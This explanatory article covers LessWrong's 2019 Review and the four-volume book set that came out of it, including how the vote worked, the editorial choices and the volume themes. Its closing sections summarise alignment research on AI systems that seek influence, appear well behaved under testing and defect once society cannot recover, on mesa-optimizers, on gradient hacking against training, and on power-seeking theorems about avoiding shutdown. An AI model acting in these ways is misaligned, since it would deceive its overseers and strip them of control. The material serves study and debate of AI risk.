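# The Engines of Cognition: the printed book set from the LessWrong 2019 Review

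## What the book set is and how the 2019 Review ranked its candidates

*The Engines of Cognition* is a set of four printed volumes containing 59 essays from LessWrong, a public forum for writing about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Nearly all first appeared there in 2019. The volumes are titled *Trust*, *Modularity*, *Incentives* and *Failure*. Ben Pace announced the set in *Book Launch* (2021) on 21 December 2021, in time for American buyers to have it by Christmas. More than 30 people wrote the essays, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and the blogger Scott Alexander.

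Yudkowsky started LessWrong in March 2009, seeding it with his own posts from an older group blog, according to a history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and activity recovered. In September 2021, three months before the books came out, the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure because it was also working on projects beyond LessWrong.

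The bookseller Angus & Robertson, in *Essays by the LessWrong Community* (2021), lists the publisher as the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit best known for its workshops on reasoning, rather than Lightcone. In 2021 Lightcone was legally part of the Center, though it made its own decisions and had its own management. It later moved to a separate nonprofit, according to its fundraising page on the grants site Manifund.

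The set had one predecessor, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, which collected posts from 2018. *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (Pace, 2020) described its five pocket-sized volumes: *Epistemology*, *Agency*, *Coordination*, *Curiosity* and *Alignment*. They held 41 of the essays that did best in a community vote, plus a few extra essays for context, some reviews and some comment threads. The last volume dealt with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It opened with essays on the pace of AI progress, to show newcomers why people worried, and went on to a long exchange in which Yudkowsky challenged a training proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Pace warned that it would be tough reading for newcomers.

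### Aims and stages of the Review

The vote behind each set is part of LessWrong's annual Review, a fairly elaborate process of nominating, reviewing and voting on posts that are at least a year old. The computer scientist William Gasarch (2022), reviewing *The Engines of Cognition*, called it a best-of-2019 collection "as decided by the readers in some fashion".

Oliver Habryka (2020), who leads the LessWrong team, opened the review in *The LessWrong 2019 Review* on 1 December 2020, the same day the 2018 books went on pre-order. He gave it three aims: to improve the incentives, feedback and rewards for people who write on the site; to produce a curated online collection and a physical book; and to create common knowledge of what the community thinks of the year's most important posts. A post's everyday score leaves this unclear because readers upvote both solid arguments and exciting guesses.

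The year's delay follows from the first aim. Habryka thought that everyday upvotes direct attention well but follow the news and only loosely track an idea's lasting importance. After a year the excitement has worn off, but readers can still remember whether a post changed how they think. Habryka also hoped that the Review would reduce "research debt", meaning good ideas that nobody has explained properly. A commenter doubted this, saying that lightly polishing old posts falls far short of the thorough re-explanation the term's inventors had in mind. The organisers answered that the Review would identify important but badly presented ideas, which other people could then explain better. They could point to at least three authors who had substantially rewritten posts during the previous Review, two of whom worked for LessWrong.

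Nominations ran from 1 to 14 December. Anyone who had registered before 2019 could nominate any post from that year, and a post needed two nominations to go forward. The period for written reviews then ran until 11 January 2021. Habryka asked reviewers how a post had been useful, how it connected to other work, whether its reasoning was sound, how the author could improve it and what should come next. A post needed at least one review to reach the ballot.

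The reviews LessWrong has collected vary widely. One writer returned to their own essay on the language model GPT-2 and sorted its claims into ones that still held, ones that had become less plausible, and ones they had made for emotional appeal without fully believing them. Another reviewer checked an essay's claim that California's prison population jumped in the 1960s and found that the population had been climbing fairly steadily since about 1945.

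### How the votes worked

Voting ran from 12 to 26 January. Each voter first sorted posts into five buckets labelled "No", "Neutral", "Good", "Important" and "Crucial". Only relative placement mattered, so a voter who called everything "Crucial" had the same effect as one who called everything "Good". The software then turned the buckets into votes. Many voters could stop there, but anyone who wanted finer control could adjust the numbers by hand.

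Those numbers followed a form of quadratic voting, in which each voter has a fixed budget and every extra vote for the same item costs more than the last. The budget was 500 points. The first vote on a post cost 1 point, the second another 2, the third another 3, and so on, so that *n* votes on one post cost 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points in all. (In the textbook version the total is *n*².) Votes against a post cost the same as votes for it. An invented ballot shows how the budget runs out:

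| Votes on each post | Number of posts | Points per post | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16 | 1 | 136 | 136 |
| +8 | 5 | 36 | 180 |
| +5 | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| +2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −4 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| **All** | **24** | | **500** |

This voter's favourite gets twice as many votes as each of the next five posts, but uses almost four times as many points. Someone who put everything into a single post could give it only 31 votes, for 496 points, whereas the same budget spread over 50 posts would give each four votes, or 200 altogether. The rule is meant to make people reveal how strongly they feel. Voters keep adding votes to a post until the next one no longer seems worth the points, so they give more votes to posts they care about more.

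A few people used a large share of their points on a single post. One cast 20 votes for a summary of the psychotherapy book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, and another cast 20 against an essay proposing a neural theory of everything. Each choice used 210 points, over two fifths of a voter's allowance. In the previous year's vote, an off-by-one error had let people cast their first vote against any post without using points, and the team accidentally reintroduced it for the first two days. After they fixed it, one early voter returned to find their ballot unexpectedly over the points limit.

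### The result

*2019 Review* (Raymond Arnold and Habryka, 2021) reported at the start of February that 88 people had voted on 116 posts. That is a small number of voters for a forum of LessWrong's size, though Habryka estimated that participation had risen between 30% and 80% over the previous year, depending on the measure. Christiano's "What failure looks like", an essay on how AI could go wrong, came first.

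Of the 88 voters, 61 had at least 1,000 karma, the points that users gain from other people's everyday votes on their posts and comments. The team published one ranking from these established users and another from all voters. The year before, only established users could vote. In the opening announcement, Habryka imagined giving about 70% of the attention to the established users' ranking and 30% to the other. By the time voting opened, the team was describing the established users' vote as the main influence on the book.

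The 70:30 split was a rough statement of intent, and nobody seems to have applied it as a formula. If it had been applied literally, the 61 voters in the first ranking would have held about 91% of the total weight, not 70%, because they also cast most of the ballots in the second ranking. Each of their ballots would have counted a little over four times as much as one from the other 27 voters.

In both years, the results showed little correlation with the posts' karma scores, which Habryka called an important sanity check. Had the two agreed, the team would have learned almost nothing from two months of nominating and reviewing that it could not have learned from the site's "sort by karma" button. The low correlation is decent evidence that the Review added information, but weak evidence that the information was good, because a noisy vote would also correlate poorly with karma. Habryka published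 no coefficient, and the way candidates were selected may also have lowered the correlation. The announcement had recommended browsing the year's posts sorted by karma to find posts to nominate. If nominators did so, most candidates would have had high scores, and correlations tend to shrink when one of the two quantities varies little.

### The essay in fourth place

One voter complained during the process of not knowing whether votes should express agreement, usefulness to the reader, or value to people who might read the post now. The instructions didn't specify, and the ballot allowed only one number per post. This ambiguity was greatest for "Book Review: The Secret Of Our Success", which established users ranked fourth, tied with an essay on combining skills.

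*Book Review: The Secret Of Our Success* (Scott Alexander, 2019) summarises a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans owe their success more to accumulated culture than to raw intelligence. Alexander recounts that European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country usually starved in places where local people lived well, using techniques that no newcomer could work out alone. The book's examples include the Inuit way of hunting seals and the slow processing of manioc, a root that contains cyanide. On this view, a tradition can contain knowledge that the people who follow it lack, and someone who reasons their way out of it may come to harm.

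During the Review, a user called Fiddler "strongly" opposed putting the essay in any collection until it had undergone major editing. Fiddler was worried partly because it was well written. Most of it consisted of long quotations that Alexander had picked for their persuasiveness, with little of the criticism that a book review normally contains. A reader who sees only the best anecdotes cannot judge the thesis, because a false thesis could also have good anecdotes behind it. Worse, some of the anecdotes appeared to be wrong or exaggerated. Alexander had later published a post of readers' corrections, but the essay up for the vote did not mention them.

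A reader had made the same factual complaint earlier, when LessWrong's moderators featured the essay on the site, and a moderator conceded that it seemed fair. Another reviewer noted that badly prepared manioc can cause dizziness and vomiting within hours, and argued that people would hardly need blind cultural evolution to discover the danger. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Henrich's example is about slow damage from small doses, which is much harder to trace to its cause. The reviewer's better point is that Henrich offered no evidence that Amazonian peoples had actually escaped the slow poisoning.

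Nobody rebutted Fiddler's review. Arnold, who ran the prizes, found this odd and asked around. A few respected users said they agreed with some of the criticism but had voted for the essay because it gave them an important frame for looking at the world. At least one comment supporting the essay also called its thesis majorly flawed but still a useful perspective.

This is a reasonable defence of voting for an essay's influence. People do get lasting use out of ideas whose first examples were shaky, and the claim that culture stores knowledge its users cannot explain does not depend on any one story about manioc. It is a much weaker defence of the essay's reliability because, as Fiddler pointed out, the anecdotes were nearly all the support the essay offered. It is not known how many of the 88 voters reasoned like Arnold's acquaintances, but the ballot showed each post's reviews to anyone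 voting on it, so a good number of them probably saw the criticism and were not swayed by it. A high rank in the 2019 Review therefore seems to mean that established users found an essay important to their thinking, but not necessarily that they had checked it.

Ben Hoffman's "Reason isn't magic", the main published reply to Alexander, ranked much lower, tying for 52nd place. It disputes the lesson drawn from manioc. Pace and the other editors printed it directly after Alexander's essay in *Trust*.

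Arnold applied the same preference when awarding the prize money. The team had offered $2,000 for authors whose posts ranked highest and up to $2,000 for the best reviews. LessWrong's record of the Review dates the awards to 20 December 2021, almost eleven months after the results and one day before the book launch. The vote largely determined the authors' prizes, but Arnold made a personal decision to add $100 for Hoffman from the reviewers' budget. Arnold also deliberately paid well for reviews that checked an essay's facts, and counted perhaps two or three of them in the whole Review.

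## How a ranked list became four themed volumes

The vote ranked 116 posts, too many to print. A member of the LessWrong team later explained that the cutoff in those years depended mostly on length. The editors decided roughly how big a set they wanted, then took posts from the top of the ranking until the space was full, skipping any that made little sense in a book. The team member gave the example of a yearly review of AI charities, which is enormously long and of little use to readers three years later.

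A post's chances of inclusion therefore depend, awkwardly, on the length of the posts above it. One very long essay near the top can push out two or three short ones near the bottom, whatever voters thought of them. The same team member wanted a more principled cut-off and tried looking for "cliffs" in the following year's results, where scores fall sharply. A commenter had once graded students in a similar way so that nobody would miss an A by a quarter of a percent.

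The limit on space was somewhat flexible. After a buyer complained that the page footers were too close to the edge, Pace replied in the comments on *Book Launch* that bigger margins would mean more pages, and that cutting an essay or two might have made room. But Pace loved all of the essays, and concluded that the real problem was the spacing between paragraphs.

### What went in and what stayed out

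The set has 59 essays, but the contents list in *Book Launch* has 60 entries because it includes *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, by Alexander Turner and Logan Smith, under both *Incentives* and *Failure*. A commenter noticed the repetition soon after the launch. *Review of The Engines of Cognition* (Gasarch, 2022) counts 16, 14, 16 and 13 essays in the four volumes. These counts match the launch page except for *Failure*, where the page lists 14, so the essay must be in *Incentives*. LessWrong's online list for *Incentives* also includes it. That list did not exist when the books came out. In *Confusion about Sequences and Review Sequences* (2021), a reader looked for one on launch day, and the team replied that it had put its effort into the books and never got around to making one.

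Gasarch also graded every essay as excellent, good or "meh". The table shows those grades alongside the number of essays in each volume that ranked in the top 15 in the established users' vote.

| Volume | Essays | From the top 15 | Excellent | Good | Meh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust* | 16 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| *Modularity* | 14 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| *Incentives* | 16 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| *Failure* | 13 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
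| **All** | **59** | **14** | **28** | **12** | **19** |

(The review's own closing tally has only 14 "meh" essays, because it gives *Modularity* one instead of six.)

Fourteen of the top 15 posts in *2019 Review* made it into print, so the editors evidently stuck close to the top of the ranking. The missing one is the tenth, Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). It begins with Heinz von Foerster, a scientist whose equations fit past data on human population startlingly well and predicted that the world would end on 13 November 2026. *Book Launch* gives no reason for the omission. The editors are unlikely to have left the essay out because Alexander had labelled it "very speculative", since the set includes many speculative essays.

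Some posts with strong admirers ranked too low to be included. "Thoughts on Human Models" warned that most concrete plans for safe AI depend on the AI having a detailed model of people, which could itself be dangerous. A colleague of one of its authors thought it was among the five or so most important posts on AI safety in five years, and was surprised that it ranked so low. The author was not surprised, and guessed that it had failed because it offered no alternative plan. The colleague hadn't reviewed it during the vote, because it was hard to know which posts needed help without running totals, and a review that simply asked for votes had felt uncouth. The post's supporters mostly made their case after the vote was over. A post's absence from the books is therefore weak evidence that readers had weighed its argument and rejected it.

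The editors also added a little material from outside the vote. Some authors wrote new postscripts, and the editors included essays that other essays refer to. The clearest example is "The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" by Jai Dhyani, which describes a habit of blaming people for any problem they get involved in, even if they leave it no worse. In one of its cases, the animal rights group PETA offered to pay a month's water bills for Detroit families that went vegan for the month. Gasarch recounts that PETA drew angry criticism, while people who had done nothing about the water bills drew none.

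Dhyani's essay comes second in *Incentives*, after Zvi Mowshowitz's "Asymmetric Justice", which cites it and is about moral accounting in which bad acts count against people but good acts earn them nothing. A reader asked whether the order should be reversed. Pace replied that the main reason for it was not wanting to open a volume with something from outside the 2019 Review. He also said that "Asymmetric Justice" makes sense on its own and that Dhyani's essay then adds depth.

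If Dhyani's essay is the only one of the 59 from outside the vote, then the other 58 are half of the 116 candidates. Since the books omit the tenth-ranked essay, the editors must have included at least one ranked 59th or lower. Being included was therefore a much weaker distinction than ranking near the top.

### The four themes

The themes were not put to a vote; the editors wrote in the foreword to *Modularity* that they had split the essays into four clusters to make them easier to remember. The order of the volumes doesn't seem to have mattered much to them. The forewords number *Modularity* second and *Incentives* third, but the description in *Book Launch* covers incentives first, and Gasarch found that the books could be read in any order.

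In the foreword to *Trust*, the editors define trust as belief in something one does not understand. They start from the Royal Society, founded in 1660 with a motto meaning "on no one's word". Science was supposed to find the truth without trusting anybody, because other people could repeat the experiments. But nobody has time to check everything, so people have to decide whether to believe a paper they haven't replicated, or an emotion whose origin they don't know. Alexander's "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out" addresses one such decision, arguing that a thinker with a few brilliant ideas is worth reading despite many bad ones, because brilliant ideas are rare and readers can throw the bad ones away. Alexander's essay on cultural knowledge and Ben Hoffman's reply also fit this volume, since they disagree about how far to trust a tradition that nobody can explain.

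*Modularity* is about systems whose parts connect in simple ways. Engineers and evolution can reuse such parts, and people can inspect them one at a time. But a part with a simple boundary can't pass on everything it contains, which leads to failures of communication and coordination. "Evolution of Modularity" by John Wentworth looks at why living things have separable parts. Raymond Arnold's "You Have About Five Words" argues that a message meant to coordinate thousands of people will shrink to roughly five words by the time it reaches them, however detailed it was at first. Elizabeth Van Nostrand's review of research on teams spread across several locations examines the same problem in companies.

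*Incentives* is about what groups reward and punish. The editors argue that a group can achieve far more than its members could separately when incentives match what people want, but can end up in a situation none of them would have chosen when they don't. Jacob Lagerros's "Unconscious Economics" explains how incentives can shape behaviour even if nobody consciously responds to them. If a market rewards pushy sellers, for instance, the others go out of business and only pushy sellers are left. In "The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology", Arnold considers how the Amish decide which technologies to accept by asking how each would affect their way of life. The editors also applied the theme to the books themselves, pointing out that the authors belonged to a community that gives status for writing and insight.

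The foreword to *Failure* covers systems that behave unexpectedly and harm the people who rely on them. It discusses how to avoid failure, recover from it and learn from it, especially failures that allow neither recovery nor learning. That emphasis suits the essays on AI and "Bioinfohazards", an essay on biological information that could do harm if it spread. It has much less to do with Jeff Kaufman's "Make more land", a proposal to fill in part of San Francisco Bay for housing, or with Lauren Lee's essay on days off. Ruben Bloom's "Why wasn't science invented in China?" discusses why China lacked neutral places where people could question old ideas. China's not inventing science was a failure only in a loose sense, because nobody was relying on China to invent it. The phrase in *Book Launch*, "failure, both personal and civilizational", describes the volume better than the foreword does.

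The boundaries between volumes are also blurry. Two of Wentworth's three essays about "gears", meaning explanations of how something works inside rather than descriptions of its inputs and outputs, are in *Trust*, and the third is in *Modularity*. Zack Davis's essay in *Incentives*, on how people can mislead others by repeating only the true facts that favour their side, would have fitted *Trust* at least as well. There is no strong reason for Wei Dai's "Forum participation as a research strategy" to be in *Modularity*. One would expect this looseness when editors sort essays that voters had already chosen for other reasons. A stricter editor could have commissioned essays to fit the themes or dropped those that didn't fit, but either would have weakened the link with the vote.

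### Rewriting old posts

*The LessWrong 2019 Review* had invited authors to correct and polish posts that might appear in the book. Turner went much further with the power-seeking essay, which is about when an agent pursuing almost any goal would do well to gain power first. Turner spent several hundred hours extending the mathematics and rewriting the accompanying paper, then restructured the essay for the Review.

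The rewrite also dealt with an error. Turner had claimed, without qualification, that agents making the best possible choices tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that this rested partly on a misreading of one of Turner's results. Turner quickly corrected the post and later found that the general claim was false. In one counterexample, an agent can move to a dead end or to a place that leaves it another choice. If the agent values rewards one step ahead at only 12% of immediate ones, and the possible rewards follow a certain lopsided distribution, the dead end is the better move about 91% of the time. The revised essay therefore sets out conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be the best choice.

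The title is the best clue to which version the editors printed. The 2019 post had "Provably Instrumentally Convergent" in its title. Turner changed this to "Robustly Instrumental" for the rewrite, after the researcher Andrew Critch asked what was converging. The book has "Convergently Instrumental", and the online essay with that title contains the rewritten text. Its acknowledgments list one group of readers who helped with version 1 and another who helped with version 2. The editors therefore almost certainly printed the rewrite, probably with some of the new terminology changed back. In May 2023 Turner added a note, which is not in the printed books, to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

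Lee made a smaller change, renaming "Rest Days vs. Recovery Days" as "Rest Days vs Zombie Days". The new title better conveys the essay's distinction between real rest and days when a person is too drained to do anything. But a reader who searched LessWrong for the printed title found nothing and wondered whether somebody had removed the post. Pace explained that it was the same post and planned to ask Lee about changing the online title too.

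People at LessWrong disagreed about how much rewriting to ask for. In the comments on *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, one team member wanted the Review to identify what was inadequate about even the best posts, then give authors time to improve them substantially before the book. The team member admitted that this was a lot to ask of busy people, and suggested a LessWrong textbook with much higher standards than the Review as a possible alternative.

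Another commenter preferred to leave rough posts rough, arguing that heavy editing makes a post somewhat less lively and the author's thinking harder to follow. Good textbooks and survey papers are new pieces of writing, and an author whose ideas have matured may need to start again. This argument is persuasive for essays whose ideas have matured, but less so for a post like Turner's, because the original contained a false claim and readers of the book would have had no comment thread to correct it.

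After the previous year's Review, a reader had raised the more practical objection that old comments no longer make sense if the author changes the post. The team pointed to a feature that let readers open earlier versions and marked comments written before a major revision. This answer mostly satisfied the reader, although the feature would be little help if the site ever disappeared.

In a yearly competition, an idea might never get into any book if its first version is too rough to win and its best explanation, in a new post a year or two later, seems too unoriginal. The commenters' main example was Hoffman's "Excerpts from a larger discussion about simulacra", which is about how people come to use statements to signal loyalty instead of describing the world. For instance, someone might warn of a lion mainly to side with the other people warning of lions. Mowshowitz was already working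 on posts that explained the idea more clearly, but they would not be eligible until the next Review. *The Engines of Cognition* includes Hoffman's excerpts.

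## The AI alignment essays and where they were placed

*The Engines of Cognition* has no separate volume on AI. Its editors spread about 15 essays on AI across all four themes, as the contents list in *Book Launch* shows. *A Map that Reflects the Territory* kept its AI alignment essays in one volume, and the set that followed *The Engines of Cognition* also had volumes on AI.

| Volume | Essays on AI | Share of volume |
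|---|---|---|
| *Trust* | "Chris Olah's views on AGI safety"; "Understanding 'Deep Double Descent'" | 2 of 16 |
| *Modularity* | "Reframing Superintelligence"; "Alignment Research Field Guide"; "The Credit Assignment Problem"; "Selection vs Control" | 4 of 14 |
| *Incentives* | "Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs"; "Risks from Learned Optimization: Introduction"; "Gradient hacking" | 3 of 16 |
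| *Failure* | "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic"; "What failure looks like"; "AI Safety 'Success Stories'"; "Reframing Impact"; "The strategy-stealing assumption"; "human psycholinguists: a critical appraisal" | 6 of 13 |

The total could easily be 14 or 16, depending on how two borderline essays are counted. It includes "human psycholinguists", which is about what the language model GPT-2 can teach linguists. It leaves out Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities", which is about decision-making in general but often comes up in arguments about AI.

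The editors did not explain in the launch announcement or the forewords why they scattered the alignment essays. But in their foreword to the 2018 alignment volume, which LessWrong has put online, they wrote that the same laws of reasoning and decision-making apply to humans and machines, and that many of the site's deepest insights about rationality came from people working on alignment. That argument would support placing essays on what a machine has reason to do among essays about people.

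Some of the placements make good sense. The foreword to *Trust* raises the question of whether to believe a machine learning system "off-distribution", meaning on inputs unlike its training data, and both AI essays in that volume are relevant to it. Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks and hopes that inspection could catch a dangerous model before anyone relies on it. "Deep double descent" is the finding that a model's errors on new data can fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows, which contradicts the textbook rule that oversized models do badly on new data. "Reframing Superintelligence" fits *Modularity* even better, since it summarises Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI may arrive as many specialised services instead of a single agent. The "Alignment Research Field Guide", which gives advice to people starting research groups, doesn't obviously belong in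 any of the four volumes.

*Failure* is the closest of the books to an alignment volume, with AI essays making up almost half of it. These include Wei Dai's "Success Stories", a list of ways that AI might turn out well.

The scattering makes the subject harder for newcomers to follow, because this set has no introduction to it like the one in the 2018 alignment volume. A reader who starts with *Trust* reaches Olah's views on AI safety in the seventh essay, but doesn't reach Christiano's description of what could go wrong until three volumes later.

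### Christiano's two routes to losing control

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which won the vote, describes two ways for people to lose control that differ from the stereotype of a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise and quickly overpowering everyone. He expects the two to interact.

The first starts from a limit on trial and error, which works only when results can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice has no quick way to measure whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than improving their lives. Machine learning is large-scale trial and error, so Christiano expects it to make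 people much better at achieving the goals that are easy to measure. A police force that optimises for few complaints might hide its failures and intimidate the people who complain.

People would notice such problems and patch them for a while. As the systems grew more complicated, the patching would also become too hard for human reasoning, so people would hand it to machines that pursue a measurable target of their own. There might never be a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

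The second route concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system seeking influence for its own purposes would also score well, because doing its job well is a good way to gain more influence. Developers therefore can't use the score to distinguish it from a system that shares their goals.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He saw reason to worry because many goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He took comfort in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But unless it had grasped the goal perfectly by then, making it slightly more eager for influence would improve its score just as well as making it understand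 the goal slightly better.

Testing might not help much. If developers promote systems that seem well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. In the scenario called "going out with a bang", the systems would stay useful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. They would then have no more reason to cooperate. Fixing every small failure promptly could make things worse, because there would be no medium-sized failures to warn people.

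This essay suits its volume because both routes end in the permanent kind of failure that LessWrong's editors emphasised in the foreword. The first route would also have fit in *Incentives*, since it is about what happens when people reward the thing they can count.

Readers argued with the essay at length, and Pace later wrote a separate summary of the discussion, partly because long comment threads are hard to cite. Dai thought that AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to cover most of the risk. For example, AI-run companies might merge far more easily than human ones, until a single AI controlled a country's whole economy. Christiano answered that this would make the existing dangers worse without changing the overall picture.

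Carl Shulman complained that readers would think the scenarios involved no robot armies. A Vox writer had already read the essay that way, taking "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that the word was misleading, since he had meant control of the military to be a central example of it. He also agreed that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

Shulman also doubted that the halfway condition in the first route could last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose everything else. This seems right, and it makes the first route look more like a stage before catastrophe than a separate outcome. Christiano had made a similar point earlier in the exchange, describing the first route as the last period, possibly a short one,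 in which anyone could have prevented disaster. Christiano also said that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, which readers could easily miss given the essay's title.

### Systems with objectives of their own

Christiano told Shulman that the only good reason to fear an AI killing everyone was a problem called inner alignment. The essay that came second in the vote is about that problem and is the introduction to a longer paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues, 2019).

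Training is a kind of search in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score on some objective. The result might be little more than a collection of useful habits, or it might be a system that does its own searching, by considering possible actions and choosing the one that best serves an objective it has acquired. Hubinger and his co-authors call the second kind of system a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it doesn't search for anything, even though people have optimised it for keeping water in. Humans do qualify, because evolution selected them for having descendants and they make elaborate plans for other purposes, including plans to avoid having children.

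The two objectives could differ if, for example, developers trained an agent to find its way out of mazes and every exit in training happened to be green. An agent whose objective was to reach the exit would score the same as one whose objective was to reach something green, so training would not favour the first. In a maze with a red exit and a green dead end, the second agent would plan an excellent route to the dead end. This mistake is worrying because the agent is still good at mazes, and so would do more damage than one that was merely confused.

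The paper separates this from what it calls outer alignment, the older problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Solving one doesn't solve the other. In the maze, the developers had rewarded exactly the right thing and still faced the first problem.

Its conclusion is conditional. If mesa-optimizers are very unlikely to appear in advanced systems, there is nothing to worry about. If they are likely and hard to prevent, developers must solve both inner and outer alignment before they can have much confidence in a highly capable system. If they are likely but preventable, it may be better to build systems that don't do this kind of search. The authors did not know which was true and called their work "still only speculative".

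The editors put the essay near the end of *Incentives*, presumably because training resembles a system of rewards. It is a good corrective to the rest of that volume because it shows that rewards can produce the right behaviour without determining what the system is trying to do. "Gradient hacking", also by Hubinger, comes next and extends the idea by describing how a mesa-optimizer that understood its training might deliberately behave in ways that stopped training from changing its objective.

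### A small case of power-seeking

Unlike those two essays, which contain no proofs, Turner and Smith's relies on several, though its main idea needs very little mathematics. The "MDPs" in its title are Markov decision processes, simple models of a game with a set of situations, moves that lead from one to another, and a reward for being in each.

Suppose an agent has two possible moves. The first leads to outcome A, where the agent stays for good. The second leads to a junction where it can choose B, C or D and then stay there. Each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent cares so much about the long run that only its final outcome matters. The four outcomes are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second move, which leads to three of them, is best for three quarters of the possible reward functions. With *n* outcomes behind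 the second move instead of three, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

Turner measures power as, roughly, the average reward over all these random goals that an agent could get from a position by playing perfectly. At A the average is 1/2. At the junction it is 3/4, because the highest of *n* such random numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). So the move that is better for most goals also leads to more power.

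The case for keeping options open gets stronger as the agent looks further ahead. An agent that cares only about the next reward compares A with the junction itself, and if the junction's reward is also random, each move is best half the time.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* applies this to noughts and crosses with random rewards for the final positions. In one position, a single move keeps five endings available, while every other move finishes the game. That move is best for half of all reward functions, and each of the others is best for a tenth. The more serious application lets A stand for being switched off. If a thousand other outcomes are available, being switched off is best for one reward function in 1,001.

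The obvious objection is that developers choose goals for a particular purpose, not at random, so we can't infer much about the goal an AI will get by counting all the goals it might have had. Turner listed other limits: the results assume a finite world that the agent can see in full, and trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner answered the objection with an analogy. Someone who learned that typing random strings usually blew up the computer and killed the typist would not feel safe typing a thesis, because they wouldn't yet know what causes the explosion. This is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't show how likely the explosion is.

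John Wentworth raised a different problem in his review. These models treat the whole world as a single object with no parts, which makes it hard to talk about resources or several agents competing for them. In a strategy game, players fight over a few resources because almost everything they might want later depends on them. Wentworth wanted a theory that started from such facts about the world. Turner replied that Wentworth was right.

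*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, replaced the assumption of independent random rewards with conditions on the symmetry of the environment. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad is skeptical that theorems of this type reveal much about the danger from AI. Turner himself later dismissed the essay because it treats reward as the thing a trained agent is trying to get, whereas he had come to think of reward as a signal that shapes the agent during training. The green-seeking agent in the maze shows the difference. In that respect, Turner and Smith's essay fits badly with "Risks from Learned Optimization", which appears in the same volume.

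### Could the voters judge these posts?

Essays on AI took the first three places in the vote. The third was Abram Demski's story about a prediction machine whose forecasts help cause the events they predict. But several people doubted whether the voters knew enough to rank such posts. In the comments on *2019 Review*, one person said they had avoided voting on many alignment posts because they felt unable to evaluate them, and another had given a large number of them zero for a similar reason. A third expected that most readers would not understand AI posts.

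This could have distorted the ranking, because the software added up votes and counted an abstention as zero. One commenter suggested averaging the votes instead. Another replied that AI posts had received about as many non-zero votes as other posts, and that ranking by average vote gave almost the same order as the official ranking.

The reply answers the arithmetic question, but it doesn't show that the people who voted on AI posts understood them. A better test would have been to count only votes from members of the Alignment Forum, a companion site for researchers, as one commenter proposed.

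The colleague who regretted not speaking up for "Thoughts on Human Models" had also worried that everybody would assume "Risks from Learned Optimization" was safe and spend their points elsewhere, but it came second. A post collecting an argument between well-known AI researchers about whether machines would seek power received only negative votes, and even the person who nominated it didn't vote for it.

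"Thoughts on Human Models" was not properly debated until after the voting; a month earlier, the debate would have given voters a basis for judging the post. A critic said that most of the dangers it listed were much smaller than the danger of misaligned AI in general. The author then gave what felt like the real reason for the post, which was that safe and dangerous reasoning about people are very hard to tell apart. The author argued that it might be easier to build an AI that thinks only about something like better transistors, and to notice if it starts thinking about people at all. The critic replied that an AI trained to design transistors would mostly learn about transistors even with a human supervising it, so the choice of task matters more than whether a human is involved. They agreed to continue in a moderated discussion.

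### Gasarch's complaint

Gasarch came to the essays from outside the field and liked the set as a whole, but called the AI essays the worst thing about the books. Gasarch's complaint was that they discussed ideas at length without trying any of them out. Gasarch rated the essay on Olah's views "meh", along with "The Credit Assignment Problem" and "The strategy-stealing assumption", which Gasarch found speculative and short of concrete examples. Dai's "Success Stories" was rated "good", though Gasarch thought five pages was too short.

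Gasarch had said the same about the 2018 set, and commenters had answered that building AI systems is hard. The review also allows that an impatient reader might be at fault. Still, the complaint is fair to Christiano's essay, which reports no experiments, and to "Risks from Learned Optimization", which says much the same about itself. It is less fair to Turner and Smith, who had proved something, or to the essay on deep double descent, which discusses experimental results.

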